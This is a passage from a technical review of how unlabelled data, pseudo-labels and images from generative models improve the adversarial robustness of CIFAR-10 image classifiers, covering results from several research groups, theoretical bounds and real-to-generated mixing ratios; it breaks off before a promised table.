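$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]+\Pr\big[\exists\,x'\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }x:\ f(x')\neq f(x)\big]$$

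The first is the ordinary error on clean images. The second, called the smoothness loss, is the chance that an attack can change the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. Like the robustness term in TRADES, it can be computed without labels. On test images it is much larger than the first. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues got 12.7% of clean test images wrong and another 41.5% wrong only under attack. Most of its error under attack was therefore of the second kind, which training can reduce without the correct labels.

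Uesato and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- UAT-OT, unsupervised adversarial training with online targets, uses no pseudo-labels. It applies the KL penalty from TRADES to the unlabelled images.
- UAT-FT, with fixed targets, takes pseudo-labels from a standard classifier and runs ordinary adversarial training on them. It is nearly identical to robust self-training, except that it uses the loss of Mądry and colleagues instead of TRADES.
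- UAT++ adds the two losses together, and worked best.

In the online version, if training can change the predictions on both the clean and the perturbed image, the network learns to give all ten classes the same probability on every unlabelled image. No attack can change this prediction, so the smoothness loss is zero, but test accuracy drops to near chance. Uesato and colleagues prevented this either by treating the clean prediction as a constant in each update or by using fixed pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels tie the stable prediction to an actual class, and they only have to be right most of the time to do so.

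To compare labelled and unlabelled images directly, they kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. The best network trained on the 4,000 alone had 32.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding the 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all the true labels were used. With only 1,000 labels, accuracy was still 47.7%. When they took the 32,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images instead, accuracy was 48.6%. Removing the labels had therefore lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and taking the images from a somewhat different source lowered it by another 5.5.

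The source of the images also caused problems at full scale. Uesato and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on all of CIFAR-10 plus mined images and tested it with MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that tries each wrong class in turn. TRADES without extra images reached 52.58% accuracy under this attack. Adding 200,000 mined images raised this to 53.35%, but adding 500,000 lowered it to 48.99% and reduced clean accuracy to 78.34%. The team attributes the drop to irrelevant images in the larger set. Its best result, 56.30%, came from 200,000 images and a much deeper network.

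Carmon and colleagues had added just as many images and gained seven points. The most likely reason for the difference is how each group chose its images. Uesato and colleagues started from images whose search words matched a class name, which left about two million. Half of these were under "dog", and deer and frogs were so scarce that the group had to include doubtful images and repeat some to reach 50,000 per class. They also had no "none of these" class for images that showed something else. The two groups also used different networks and losses, so this explanation is a guess.

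The other two papers of 2019 kept the same set of CIFAR-10 images and only removed some labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) treats the current network's predictions as true labels and updates them at every training step. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single pseudo-label with soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, and weights them according to the adversarial loss. *Adversarial self-training for robustness and generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also uses no separate labeller. It takes a confident prediction on a randomly altered copy of an image as the pseudo-label and trains the network to make the same prediction on an attacked copy. Li, Wu and colleagues report that adding this to a wide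 range of adversarial training methods improves robustness, including against perturbations larger than those used in training.

### What wrong labels do to an average

Carmon's and Uesato's groups both proved that unlabelled examples are enough in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where the two classes are clouds of points centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The learning procedure has the same two stages as the practical method. It first averages $y_i x_i$ over the labelled points to get an intermediate classifier $w$. It then gives each of $m$ unlabelled points the pseudo-label $\hat y_i=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x_i)$ and uses the average of $\hat y_i x_i$ as the final classifier.

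In this model, the additional examples that robustness requires can all be unlabelled. Uesato and colleagues prove that a single labelled example and $m\ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, when the noise satisfies $\sigma\le\tfrac{1}{32}d^{1/4}$. Schmidt and colleagues had proved the same rate, up to the constant, for labelled examples. Carmon and colleagues allow for noisier data, where reaching an ordinary error of 1/3 takes $n_0$ labels. Adding $288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled points to those $n_0$ labelled ones brings the expected robust error to at most 0.1%. When every point is labelled, their bound is $4\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. The constants come from the proofs and are probably far from tight, so their ratio of 72 shouldn't be read as the number of unlabelled points needed to replace a labelled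 one.

It may seem surprising that one labelled example is enough, since the intermediate classifier built from it makes many mistakes. To see why they do so little damage, write each point as its class centre plus noise, $x_i=y_i\theta^*+\text{noise}$. Multiplying by the pseudo-label gives $\hat y_i y_i\,\theta^*$ plus noise, where $\hat y_i y_i$ is +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. If labels are wrong at random with rate $e$, then on average

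$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i x_i\;\approx\;(1-e)\,\theta^*-e\,\theta^*\;=\;(1-2e)\,\theta^*$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, nine points out of ten add $\theta^*$ and one subtracts it, which leaves 80% of the signal. The signal's direction doesn't change, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on direction.

Wrong labels weaken the signal without reducing the noise, so training takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples when a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong. The factor is about 1.6 at $e=10\%$, 9 when a third of the labels are wrong, and 100 at 45%. At 50%, no amount of data helps. The proof by Carmon and colleagues requires only a sixth of the signal to remain, which would allow for random errors in up to about 42% of the labels.

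Irrelevant images have much the same effect. If only a fraction $r$ of the unlabelled points belong to either class and the rest are pure noise, the signal shrinks to $r$ times its size. The total number of points must then grow by a factor of $1/r^2$, and the number of relevant ones by a factor of $1/r$, as Carmon and colleagues prove.

### Why real errors are worse than random ones

A real labeller's errors are systematic, because it mislabels the points that fall on the wrong side of its boundary. In the Gaussian model, these errors add a small multiple of $w$, the intermediate classifier, to the final average, and more data won't remove it. In a rough calculation with $d=3{,}072$, $\sigma=d^{1/4}$ and a single label, the labeller is wrong about 16% of the time and the added term is about a tenth as large as the signal. This error does little harm in the model because it lies along one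 direction out of thousands.

Wrong labels can do more harm with images, especially when the errors are concentrated in one kind of image. Suppose that 10% of cat images get a random wrong label. Among cats of any particular kind, such as grey ones seen from behind, about nine in ten still have the right label, and the errors are spread over nine other classes. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will classify them correctly. With ten classes, this works in principle even when half of all labels are wrong, because the right class still has 50% of the labels and each wrong class has under 6%. A standard classifier with the same overall error rate might label nearly every ordinary cat correctly but label most grey cats seen from behind as "dog". The most common label for those images is then wrong, and adding more images labelled the same way reinforces the error.

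Mislabelled images also tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, where a classifier confuses them. Robustness depends on how far images lie from this boundary, and adversarial training on a mislabelled image pushes the boundary further into the image's true class.

Uesato and colleagues found that a labeller's real errors did more harm than random ones, but the difference was fairly small. They trained labellers on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%, and used them to label 16,000 other images for UAT-FT. In separate runs, they replaced labels with random wrong ones. Another 4,000 images kept their true labels throughout. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level as random errors rose to 20%, and as real errors rose from 7% to 23%. When about half of the labels were wrong, the network still beat the best network trained without the extra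 images, by 8.0 points with random errors and by 6.3 points with real ones.

Labelling errors mattered much more in ordinary training, where accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of labeller error, so the new network ended up little better than its labeller. One would expect this, since the new network learns only the labeller's answers from the extra images. In adversarial training it also learns to keep those answers stable, and an image with a wrong label is still useful for that.

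### How accurate the labeller must be for generated images

Gowal and colleagues ran a similar test with a million DDPM images. They used seven labellers, whose accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images ranged from 36% to 96%, and found that more accurate labellers gave more robust networks. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of networks trained with one of the weaker labellers and with the one they normally used.

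| Labels for the generated images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| From a 74.47%-accurate classifier | 58.15 | 59.83 |
| From a 95.68%-accurate classifier | 60.73 | 63.58 |
| No generated images | 54.44 | 57.14 |

Networks trained with a labeller that gets one test image in four wrong still beat the previous record of 57.14%. But the loss was larger than the level curves of Uesato and colleagues would suggest. With the weaker labeller, the smaller network kept about 60% of its gain from generated images and the larger one only about 40%. Perhaps the larger network has enough capacity to learn the labeller's mistakes in more detail, but the experiment doesn't test this.

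The standard classifier is accurate enough on CIFAR-10 that better labels could add little. The choice of labels should matter more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The standard WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained on it reached only 80.47% accuracy.

### Labels from the generator

A class-conditional generative model can also supply the labels. It takes a class as input during training and sampling, so one can generate 500,000 images from the class "cat" and label them all "cat". This method doesn't need the standard classifier, but some labels may still be wrong, because the model may generate something closer to a dog when given the class "cat".

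Wang and colleagues used the class-conditional version of EDM, and for sets of more than a million images they took the requested class as the label without further checks. For their sets of one million CIFAR-10 images, they generated five million images, 500,000 per class, scored each with a standard classifier, and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. The requested class was still the label, but the classifier could remove images that looked wrong for it. For comparison, they generated five million images with the unconditional EDM, labelled each with the class the standard classifier predicted, and kept the 100,000 most confidently classified images per class.

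They repeated the comparison with different numbers of sampling steps, which changes image quality. The table shows some of the results for a WRN-28-10.

| EDM images | Sampling steps | FID | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 |
| Unconditional | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76 | 62.45 |
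| Unconditional | 10 | 2.64 | 89.40 | 61.92 |

With equal numbers of steps, class-conditional images gave 0.6 to 0.9 points more robust accuracy than unconditional ones at all eight settings tested. Better image quality probably doesn't fully explain this, although the class-conditional sets also had the lower FID each time. Class-conditional images made in 10 steps have a worse FID than unconditional ones made in 20 (2.48 against 1.96), but still gave higher robust accuracy. That margin is only 0.36 points, and repeated runs of one such training had a standard deviation of 0.12, so it isn't overwhelming evidence on its own. The difference in clean accuracy, 1.2 points against a standard deviation of 0.15, is much less likely to be due to chance.

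Better labels are a natural explanation for the difference in results between class-conditional and unconditional images. They would affect clean accuracy most, because TRADES uses the label only in its clean term, and clean accuracy does show the larger difference. After filtering, a class-conditional image's label is usually supported by both the generator, which produced the image for that class, and the classifier, which classified it confidently. An unconditional image's label is supported only by the classifier. However, the images differ as well as the labels, so this comparison can't show which is responsible. Training another network on the class-conditional images with labels from the standard classifier could separate the two effects.

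The filter's value is doubtful. It removes some mislabelled images, but also the unusual ones, which may be the most useful for moving the boundary. Wang and colleagues also trained the same network for the same number of epochs on five million unfiltered class-conditional images. The network reached 64.05%, compared with 63.35% when trained on the best million out of five million. Discarding four fifths of the images thus seems to have done more harm than keeping their worse labels would have. Filtering makes more sense for weaker generators such as BigGAN and VDVAE, and Gowal and colleagues used it for both.

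### Label smoothing

Label smoothing makes training less sensitive to any single label. It takes a small share $s$ from the labelled class's probability of 1 and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and $s=0.1$, a "cat" label becomes 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Training then no longer pushes the network's confidence towards 1, which limits how strongly the network fits a wrong label.

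Wang and colleagues tested label smoothing with a million EDM images on CIFAR-10. Smoothing of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35% and clean accuracy from 90.40% to 91.12%. Smoothing of 0.2 gave 63.27% robust and 91.23% clean accuracy. At 0.4, robust accuracy was barely higher than without smoothing.

It's unclear how much of this has to do with wrong pseudo-labels. Researchers had already used label smoothing against robust overfitting in networks trained only on real images, where the labels are reliable. Label smoothing is also a crude description of a labeller's mistakes, because it gives a cat the same small probability of being a truck as of being a dog. The standard classifier's own probabilities would distinguish the two, and training on those soft labels is close to distillation.

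## Why do images generated from the same training set help at all?

Everything the DDPM learns about cats and trucks comes from the 50,000 training images, and its samples combine this with unrelated random noise. The data-processing inequality therefore implies that the samples can't contain more information about the world than the training images do. The pseudo-labels add none either, because the standard classifier learned from the same images. The web photographs that researchers added in 2019 could provide new information because each was a new observation. In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Xing, Song and Cheng try to explain why generated images improve robustness anyway.

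Generated images can help because adversarial training does not make full use of the 50,000 real training images. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million DDPM images and no real ones. It reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the real test images, compared with 48.7% for a ResNet-18 trained on the real training images. The DDPM was trained only on those same real images, so its output held no more information than they did. Adversarial training on the real images must therefore have left some of their information unused.

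Generated data would add almost nothing in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Their lower bound on the number of training examples needed also applies to algorithms that fit a generative model and sample from it, and plain averaging already comes close to that bound. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the real images evidently contain enough information to train a better network than ordinary adversarial training finds.

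### What generated images save and what they cost

Sehwag and colleagues give a way to do the accounting. They define the average robustness of a classifier $h$ on a distribution $D$ as

$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

This is the average distance from an image to the nearest point that $h$ assigns to a wrong class. An image that $h$ already gets wrong counts as zero. Suppose that $h$ learns from a sample $S$ of a proxy distribution $\tilde D$, such as the output of a DDPM. Its expected robustness on real images is then at least

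$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,S)\big]-\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,S)\big]\Big|-\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)\big]\Big|$$

Robustness on real images is robustness on the training sample minus two penalties. The generalisation penalty is the change in robustness between the training sample and fresh images from the same source. The distribution-shift penalty is the change in robustness between generated and real images.

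Training on real images has no shift penalty, but the generalisation penalty is large, as robust overfitting shows. A generative model can produce as many images as computing time allows, which shrinks the generalisation penalty. It also introduces a shift penalty, which more samples don't reduce. Generated images help if they reduce the generalisation penalty by more than the shift penalty they add, and this doesn't require any new information.

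How well robustness carries over from generated images to real ones depends heavily on the generator. Gowal and colleagues found that a WRN-28-10 did better when trained on a million DDPM images alone than on the 50,000 real ones. The DDPM-trained network reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the real test images and about 64% on fresh DDPM images. When they used BigGAN images instead, the network reached about 95% on fresh BigGAN images but only 43.34% on real ones.

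Sehwag and colleagues bound the shift penalty by a distance between the two distributions, the conditional Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x'')\sim J}\,d(x,x'')\Big]$$

Within each class, $J$ is a way of pairing real images $x$ with generated images $x''$. The infimum picks the pairing with the smallest average distance, and the outer expectation averages over classes. Their theorem is that, if the classes are equally frequent in both distributions, every classifier $h$ satisfies

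$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)\big|\le \mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof mainly uses the triangle inequality. If a real image $x$ has a generated partner $x''$, and the nearest misclassified point to $x''$ is at distance $r$, then that point is at most $r+d(x,x'')$ from $x$. It also counts as misclassified for $x$, because the two images have the same label. So $h$ is at most $d(x,x'')$ more robust at $x$ than at $x''$. Averaging over all pairs gives one direction of the inequality, and swapping the real and generated images gives the other.

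The theorem holds for any classifier and any generator, but its bound is hard to calculate. A network with 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 has an average ℓ∞ robustness of at least 4.8/255. If its robustness isn't much greater than that, the bound is informative only when generated images can be matched to real ones to within about 5/255 in every colour value. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between real and generated images is generally hard to estimate from samples. The bound also concerns average robustness, which can increase on images that already withstand attacks at 8/255 without raising robust accuracy at that size.

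### Four sufficient conditions

Gowal and colleagues ask when generated images could replace real ones completely. They consider an ideal version of training with α = 0, in which the supply of generated images is unlimited and the inner maximisation is exact. They compare the best classifier for generated images with pseudo-labels to the best classifier for real images with true labels. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution of real images, $\hat\mu$ that of generated ones, $X$ the set of realistic images, $f^*$ the true labelling and $f_{\text{NR}}$ the standard classifier. The conditions are:

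1. **Accurate labeller.** $f_{\text{NR}}(x)=f^*(x)$ for every realistic image $x$.
2. **Matching distribution.** $\hat\mu(W)=\mu(W)$ for every measurable set $W$ of realistic images.
3. **Unlikely adversarial examples.** The generator has probability zero of producing an image $x+\delta$ that lies within the budget of a realistic $x$ and to which the labeller gives a different label from $x$.
4. **Sufficient coverage.** $\hat\mu(W)>0$ for every open set $W$ of realistic images.

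Their Proposition 1 covers a classifier of limited capacity, which can't fit every image and has to concentrate on the most common ones. Conditions 1 and 2 are then sufficient. The proof takes one step. If the images have the same distribution and labels, the two training problems are identical and therefore have the same solutions.

Proposition 2 covers a classifier of unlimited capacity and assumes conditions 3 and 4 instead of a matching distribution. Condition 3 rules out conflicting labels in the neighbourhood of a realistic image, so some classifier makes no errors on the generated images even under attack. Condition 4 requires the generator to produce images in every region of realistic images, so a classifier that failed in one of these regions would also make errors on generated images. The labels in these regions are correct by condition 1, so a classifier with no errors on generated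 images has none on real images.

This would explain why even a poor generator can help. Most of its images can be nonsense, as long as the rest cover every kind of realistic image and the classifier is large enough to learn the nonsense too.

Both results are very idealised. Condition 2 assumes a perfect generator, but the question is whether 50,000 images are enough to train one. Proposition 2 places no limit on how rare realistic images may be, so a generator that produced one realistic image in $10^{100}$ samples would satisfy condition 4.

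Condition 3 is also stricter than it looks. A standard classifier has adversarial examples near almost every image, and any generator that gives every region some probability will occasionally produce one. The proof also seems to have a gap, because condition 3 only covers the area around realistic images. The generator may produce unrealistic images that lie close together on opposite sides of the labeller's boundary. No classifier can be robust on all of those, so none can reach the zero error on generated images that the proof requires.

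### Samples from a Gaussian

Gowal and colleagues tested how poor a generator can be and still help. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images and sampled 100,000 images from it. A Gaussian keeps only the average image and the correlations between pairs of colour values, so its samples are extremely blurry. Their FID is 117.62, compared with 3.15 for DDPM.

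They mixed the million samples with real images in different proportions and trained a WRN-28-10. With 80% real images, robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 55.37%. The gain of 0.93 points is a little over twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, and 80% was the best share they tried, so this figure alone would be weak evidence. But robust accuracy improved at every share they tried from 50% to 90%. Below 50%, it dropped.

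Realistic detail cannot be the only source of the gain, since these images have none. The result fits Proposition 2 loosely at best, because a Gaussian assigns some probability everywhere, which violates condition 3.

### Tests with a known distribution

The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so Gowal and colleagues tested their conditions on an artificial one. They treated images from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), as the real data. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, which is trained alongside it, can't tell from real ones. The "real" test set was 10,000 BigGAN images held out of training. The training set mixed BigGAN images with Gaussian samples, so the researchers could set the exact distance between the training and test distributions.

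In a test of the matching distribution, a ResNet-18, a WRN-28-10 and a WRN-70-16 all became more robust as the share of BigGAN images in training rose from 0% to 100%. The differences between them also shrank, until all three made few errors under attack, so network size hardly matters when the match is good.

One experiment tested coverage with a mixture of 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images, varying the number of classes the BigGAN images came from, from none to all ten. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes, but much less for small networks. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 percentage points higher than the ResNet-18's. Small networks apparently use up their capacity on the blurry Gaussian samples, while large ones can also learn the useful BigGAN images.

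These results support the distinction between limited and unlimited capacity, but the effects probably wouldn't be the same size on photographs. BigGAN images are far easier to classify robustly than photographs are, as the 95% figure above shows.

### Nearest neighbours

A useful generator has to produce images that resemble real ones without repeating the training images. FID doesn't detect such copying, so Gowal and colleagues introduced two measures based on nearest neighbours.

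To measure complementarity, they pooled 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 generated images. They then found each generated image's nearest neighbour in the pool, using features from the Inception network, and recorded which set the neighbour came from. With an ideal generator, each set would supply a third of the neighbours. Too many from the training set indicate copying, while too many from the generated set indicate that the samples are either far from real images or too similar to each other.

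To measure coverage, they found each generated image's nearest neighbour in the test set alone and counted the distinct neighbours. They did the same for the training set. If a generator produces only a few kinds of image, many of its images share the same neighbours, so it scores low.

The table shows their results for the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from each source. The mixup images are blends of pairs of training images. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images by decoding random codes.

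| Source | Neighbour in training set (%) | Neighbour in test set (%) | Neighbour among generated (%) | Coverage of test set (%) | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.3 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 45.6 | 7.71 | – |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 12.2 | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 12.0 | 12.1 | 75.9 | 33.8 | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 15.0 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 39.1 | 13.78 | 55.99 |
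| StyleGAN2 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 48.3 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 29.3 | 29.2 | 41.5 | 49.1 | 3.15 | 60.73 |

The blended images that mixup produces stay close to the training set, which may be why mixup does little to reduce robust overfitting. Among the generators, robust accuracy is higher when the generated images cover more of the test set and when a larger share of their neighbours are real images.

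StyleGAN2, another GAN, has a better FID than DDPM, but training with its images gave 2.56 points less robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suspect that it memorises the training set slightly. The neighbour shares are weak evidence for this on their own, because with 10,000 images a difference of 0.9 points between training and test neighbours could easily be chance. Coverage is better evidence, since StyleGAN2 covers 50.2% of the training images but 48.3% of the test images, whereas DDPM covers 49.1% of each. Still, these are small differences to explain a 2.56-point gap, and Gowal and colleagues warn against relying too much on distances in Inception's feature space.

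### Telling real from generated under attack

Sehwag and colleagues found a measure that separates the two generators much more clearly. It starts from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. An ordinary discriminator is no use for ranking generators, because even a four-layer network was right almost 100% of the time for every generator they tried. Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker change each image by up to ε and trained the discriminator to withstand the attack. If $\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon$ is the highest accuracy that any discriminator can reach at budget ε, their measure is

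$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

When the two distributions are close, small perturbations are enough to reduce the discriminator to guessing, and ARC is small.

ARC is at most a quarter of the distance in their theorem. Suppose we pair the real and generated images as before. If two partners are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where no discriminator can tell them apart. The discriminator's accuracy is then at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Pr[d(x,x'')>2\varepsilon]$, and integrating over ε gives $\mathrm{ARC}\le\tfrac14\,\mathrm{cwd}$. A large ARC therefore proves that the distributions are far apart, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close, which would be more useful.

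ARC still predicted robust accuracy very well. Sehwag and colleagues sampled a million images from each of seven generators, trained a ResNet-18 on each set without real images, and ranked the generators by robust accuracy on the real test set. ARC gave the same ranking, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 tries. DDPM had an ARC of 0.06 and a robust accuracy of 53.1%, while StyleGAN had an ARC of 0.32 and a robust accuracy of 45.0%. FID ranked StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last, although training on WGAN-ALP's images gave 43.5% robust accuracy and training on images from DiffBigGAN, which had a much better FID, gave only 32.4%.

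Of the seven generative models, only DDPM beat the 48.7% that the same network reached with real images. For the other six, the harm from distribution shift outweighed the benefit when the network trained only on generated images.

### Why clean training gains less

The objection that images generated from the same training set add no new information applies equally to ordinary training, so an explanation should also cover why ordinary training gains so little from generated images and pseudo-labels. Xing and colleagues offer such an explanation in a simple setting, mainly linear and logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks.

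Suppose that $y=\theta_0^\top x+\text{noise}$, where the inputs $x$ are Gaussian with covariance Σ. The best model without an attacker is $\theta_0$, whatever Σ is. Against an attacker with budget ε, the best model is

$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+c_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

for some positive number $c_\varepsilon$. If the coordinates are independent and $c_\varepsilon=1$, a coordinate with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight and one with variance ¼ keeps 20%. An attack of a given size can drown out a coordinate that varies little, so a robust model relies on it less. To find this model, one has to know how the inputs vary as well as how they determine the label, and unlabelled inputs are informative about their variation.

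Xing and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. If the length of $\theta_0$ is at most $b_0$, the worst-case excess error of any method under attack is at least a constant times the larger of two quantities. The first is the smallest achievable error in estimating $\theta_0$. The second is $\varepsilon^2b_0^2$ times the smallest achievable error in estimating Σ, which additional unlabelled inputs can reduce. Without an attack, ε = 0, so the second quantity is zero.

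They also split the excess error of the recipe itself into a label term, a generator term and a cross term. The label term comes from mistakes in the pseudo-labels. In ordinary regression with unlimited generated inputs, the new model reproduces the model that supplied the labels, including its errors, so it is no more accurate. Uesato and colleagues had seen nearly the same in their experiments with ordinary training. Under attack, the labeller's errors matter less. The attacker changes the new model's input but not the input that determined the label, so the loss is more sensitive to the new model's weights than to the labeller's. In the calculations for linear regression, the label term falls far below the error of adversarial training on real data alone as ε grows.

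The generator adds error because generated inputs differ from real ones. With a perfect generator, this error disappears as the number of samples grows. With an imperfect one, a bias remains, and its contribution to the error is multiplied by $\big(n_2/(n_1+n_2)\big)^2$ for $n_1$ real and $n_2$ generated samples. This explains the Gaussian experiment fairly well. The factor is 0.64 when 80% of the images are generated but only 0.04 when 20% are, so in the second case even a large bias adds little error, while the additional images still reduce the variance.

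The main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the training data, so it doesn't resolve the objection. Xing and colleagues deal with that case in a separate example. If coordinates far apart are known to be only weakly correlated, as distant pixels in an image might be, one can estimate Σ from the training set more accurately than by computing the sample covariance. Ordinary adversarial training has no simple way to use this knowledge, but a generator can use it, and training on the generator's samples passes the benefit on to the classifier. Given enough samples, the error from the generator becomes negligible next to the error from the labels.

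In this example, the gain comes from a correct assumption built into the generator. A DDPM's architecture and denoising task could plausibly play the same role for natural images, but the proof covers only Gaussian inputs and simple models.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also leave the question open. They trained networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, and found that pictures with pseudo-labels improved robustness as much as the same number with true labels. This supports the claim that pseudo-labels are nearly as useful as true labels. But the experiments used other photographs of aeroplanes and cars in place of images from an ideal generator, and those photographs contained new information.

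### Are generated images simply easier?

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that generated images may help because they are easier to classify than real ones. The explanations above all assume instead that generated images help more the closer they are to real ones.

Hu and colleagues worked with networks whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input. If the top class leads by a large enough margin, this limit guarantees that no perturbation of the allowed size can change the prediction. The same limit makes it hard for these networks to fit even the CIFAR-10 training set. Against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255, a network trained on real images was provably correct on 69.2% of test images. Training only on images generated by EDM raised this to 75.4%, and training on three generated images for every real one raised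 it to 78.1%.

Training accuracy can rise faster on generated images than on real ones. One possible explanation is that a network with little capacity uses much of it to memorise hard real images, such as outliers and images near the boundary between two classes. Generated images reduce the share of hard ones, which leaves more capacity for a robust boundary. Ordinary networks fit hard images easily and learn from them. That would explain why too many generated images can lower the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, as a 2023 ImageNet study found.

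If this is right, the objection that generated images add no new information loses its force, because replacing hard images with easier ones requires none. Some outside information did enter their experiments, though, because they used a network pre-trained on 940 million other pictures to discard the worst fifth of the generated images. This filter added only about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues extend the idea to adversarial training. Most earlier work attributes the benefit to the quality of the generated images, but they suggest that quality "might not be the most essential factor". Their evidence is indirect. A network trained with generated images needs slightly fewer independent features to keep its clean accuracy, which they say may be related to the images being easier.

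Limited capacity may not explain why generated images help in ordinary adversarial training, which fits its training images too closely, whereas the networks of Hu and colleagues underfit. Even for networks of the kind they studied, it may not be the full explanation. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks up towards a billion parameters and reports that clean accuracy keeps improving while provable accuracy falls. It also remedies this by adding generated images, using the set that Hu and colleagues had made. If generated images helped only by sparing capacity, larger networks should need them less.

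The BigGAN results are even harder to reconcile with this explanation. BigGAN's images are much easier to classify under attack than DDPM's, with accuracy of about 95% compared with 64%. Yet they raised robust accuracy on real images by only 1.5 percentage points, while DDPM's raised it by more than six. Ease of classification may contribute to the gain from DDPM images, but it can't explain why they help more than BigGAN's.

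## How should real and generated images be mixed, and what happens to clean accuracy?

The best share of real images in each batch, α, depends on where the generated images come from. The blurry Gaussian samples made a network more robust when they filled a fifth of each batch, but less robust when they filled more than half. DDPM images work well at 70% of the batch. Raising α makes the training images more realistic and more of the labels correct, but it reduces variety because the real images all come from the same 50,000 pictures.

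### Mixing as a change of generator

Gowal and colleagues have a short derivation that makes the first half of this exact. Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the loss at the worst perturbation of an image $x$ with label $y$. Define a merged distribution $\hat D'$ that yields a random training image with probability α and a generated image otherwise. Define also a merged labeller, which knows the true labels $f^*(x)$ of the training images and copies the standard classifier everywhere else:

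$$f'_{\text{NR}}(x)=\begin{cases}f^*(x) & \text{if } x\in D_{\text{train}}\\ f_{\text{NR}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The mixed objective then collapses into a single term:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\big[\ell(x,f_{\text{NR}}(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D'}\big[\ell(x,f'_{\text{NR}}(x))\big]$$

The right-hand side is the recipe with α = 0 but a different generator and labeller. The conditions under which generated images can replace real ones therefore apply to the merged pair.

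Both members of the pair improve as α rises. If the standard classifier mislabels a fraction $e$ of the generated images, the merged labeller is wrong on only $(1-\alpha)e$ of the mixture. With an error rate of 4.3% and α = 0.3, that is 3.0%. The merged distribution also moves towards the real one. If the training set were a perfect stand-in for the distribution μ of real images, every set $W$ of images would satisfy

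$$\hat\mu'(W)-\mu(W)=(1-\alpha)\big(\hat\mu(W)-\mu(W)\big)$$

and the gap would shrink in proportion to 1 − α.

In the experiments, α = 1 is not the best choice, although this consideration alone would make it so. The training set approximates μ poorly because it is finite. At α = 1, the merged distribution gives zero probability to every region without a training image, which violates the coverage condition, and the network overfits. Gowal and colleagues say that raising α reduces complementarity, meaning that fewer of the images add anything to the training set. The derivation does not quantify this loss, so the best α has to be found by experiment.

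### Sweeps over the real-data share

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at many values of α, from generated images only to real images only, with a million images from each of four generators. They measured each network's clean accuracy. The table shows the largest gain over training on real images alone, in percentage points.

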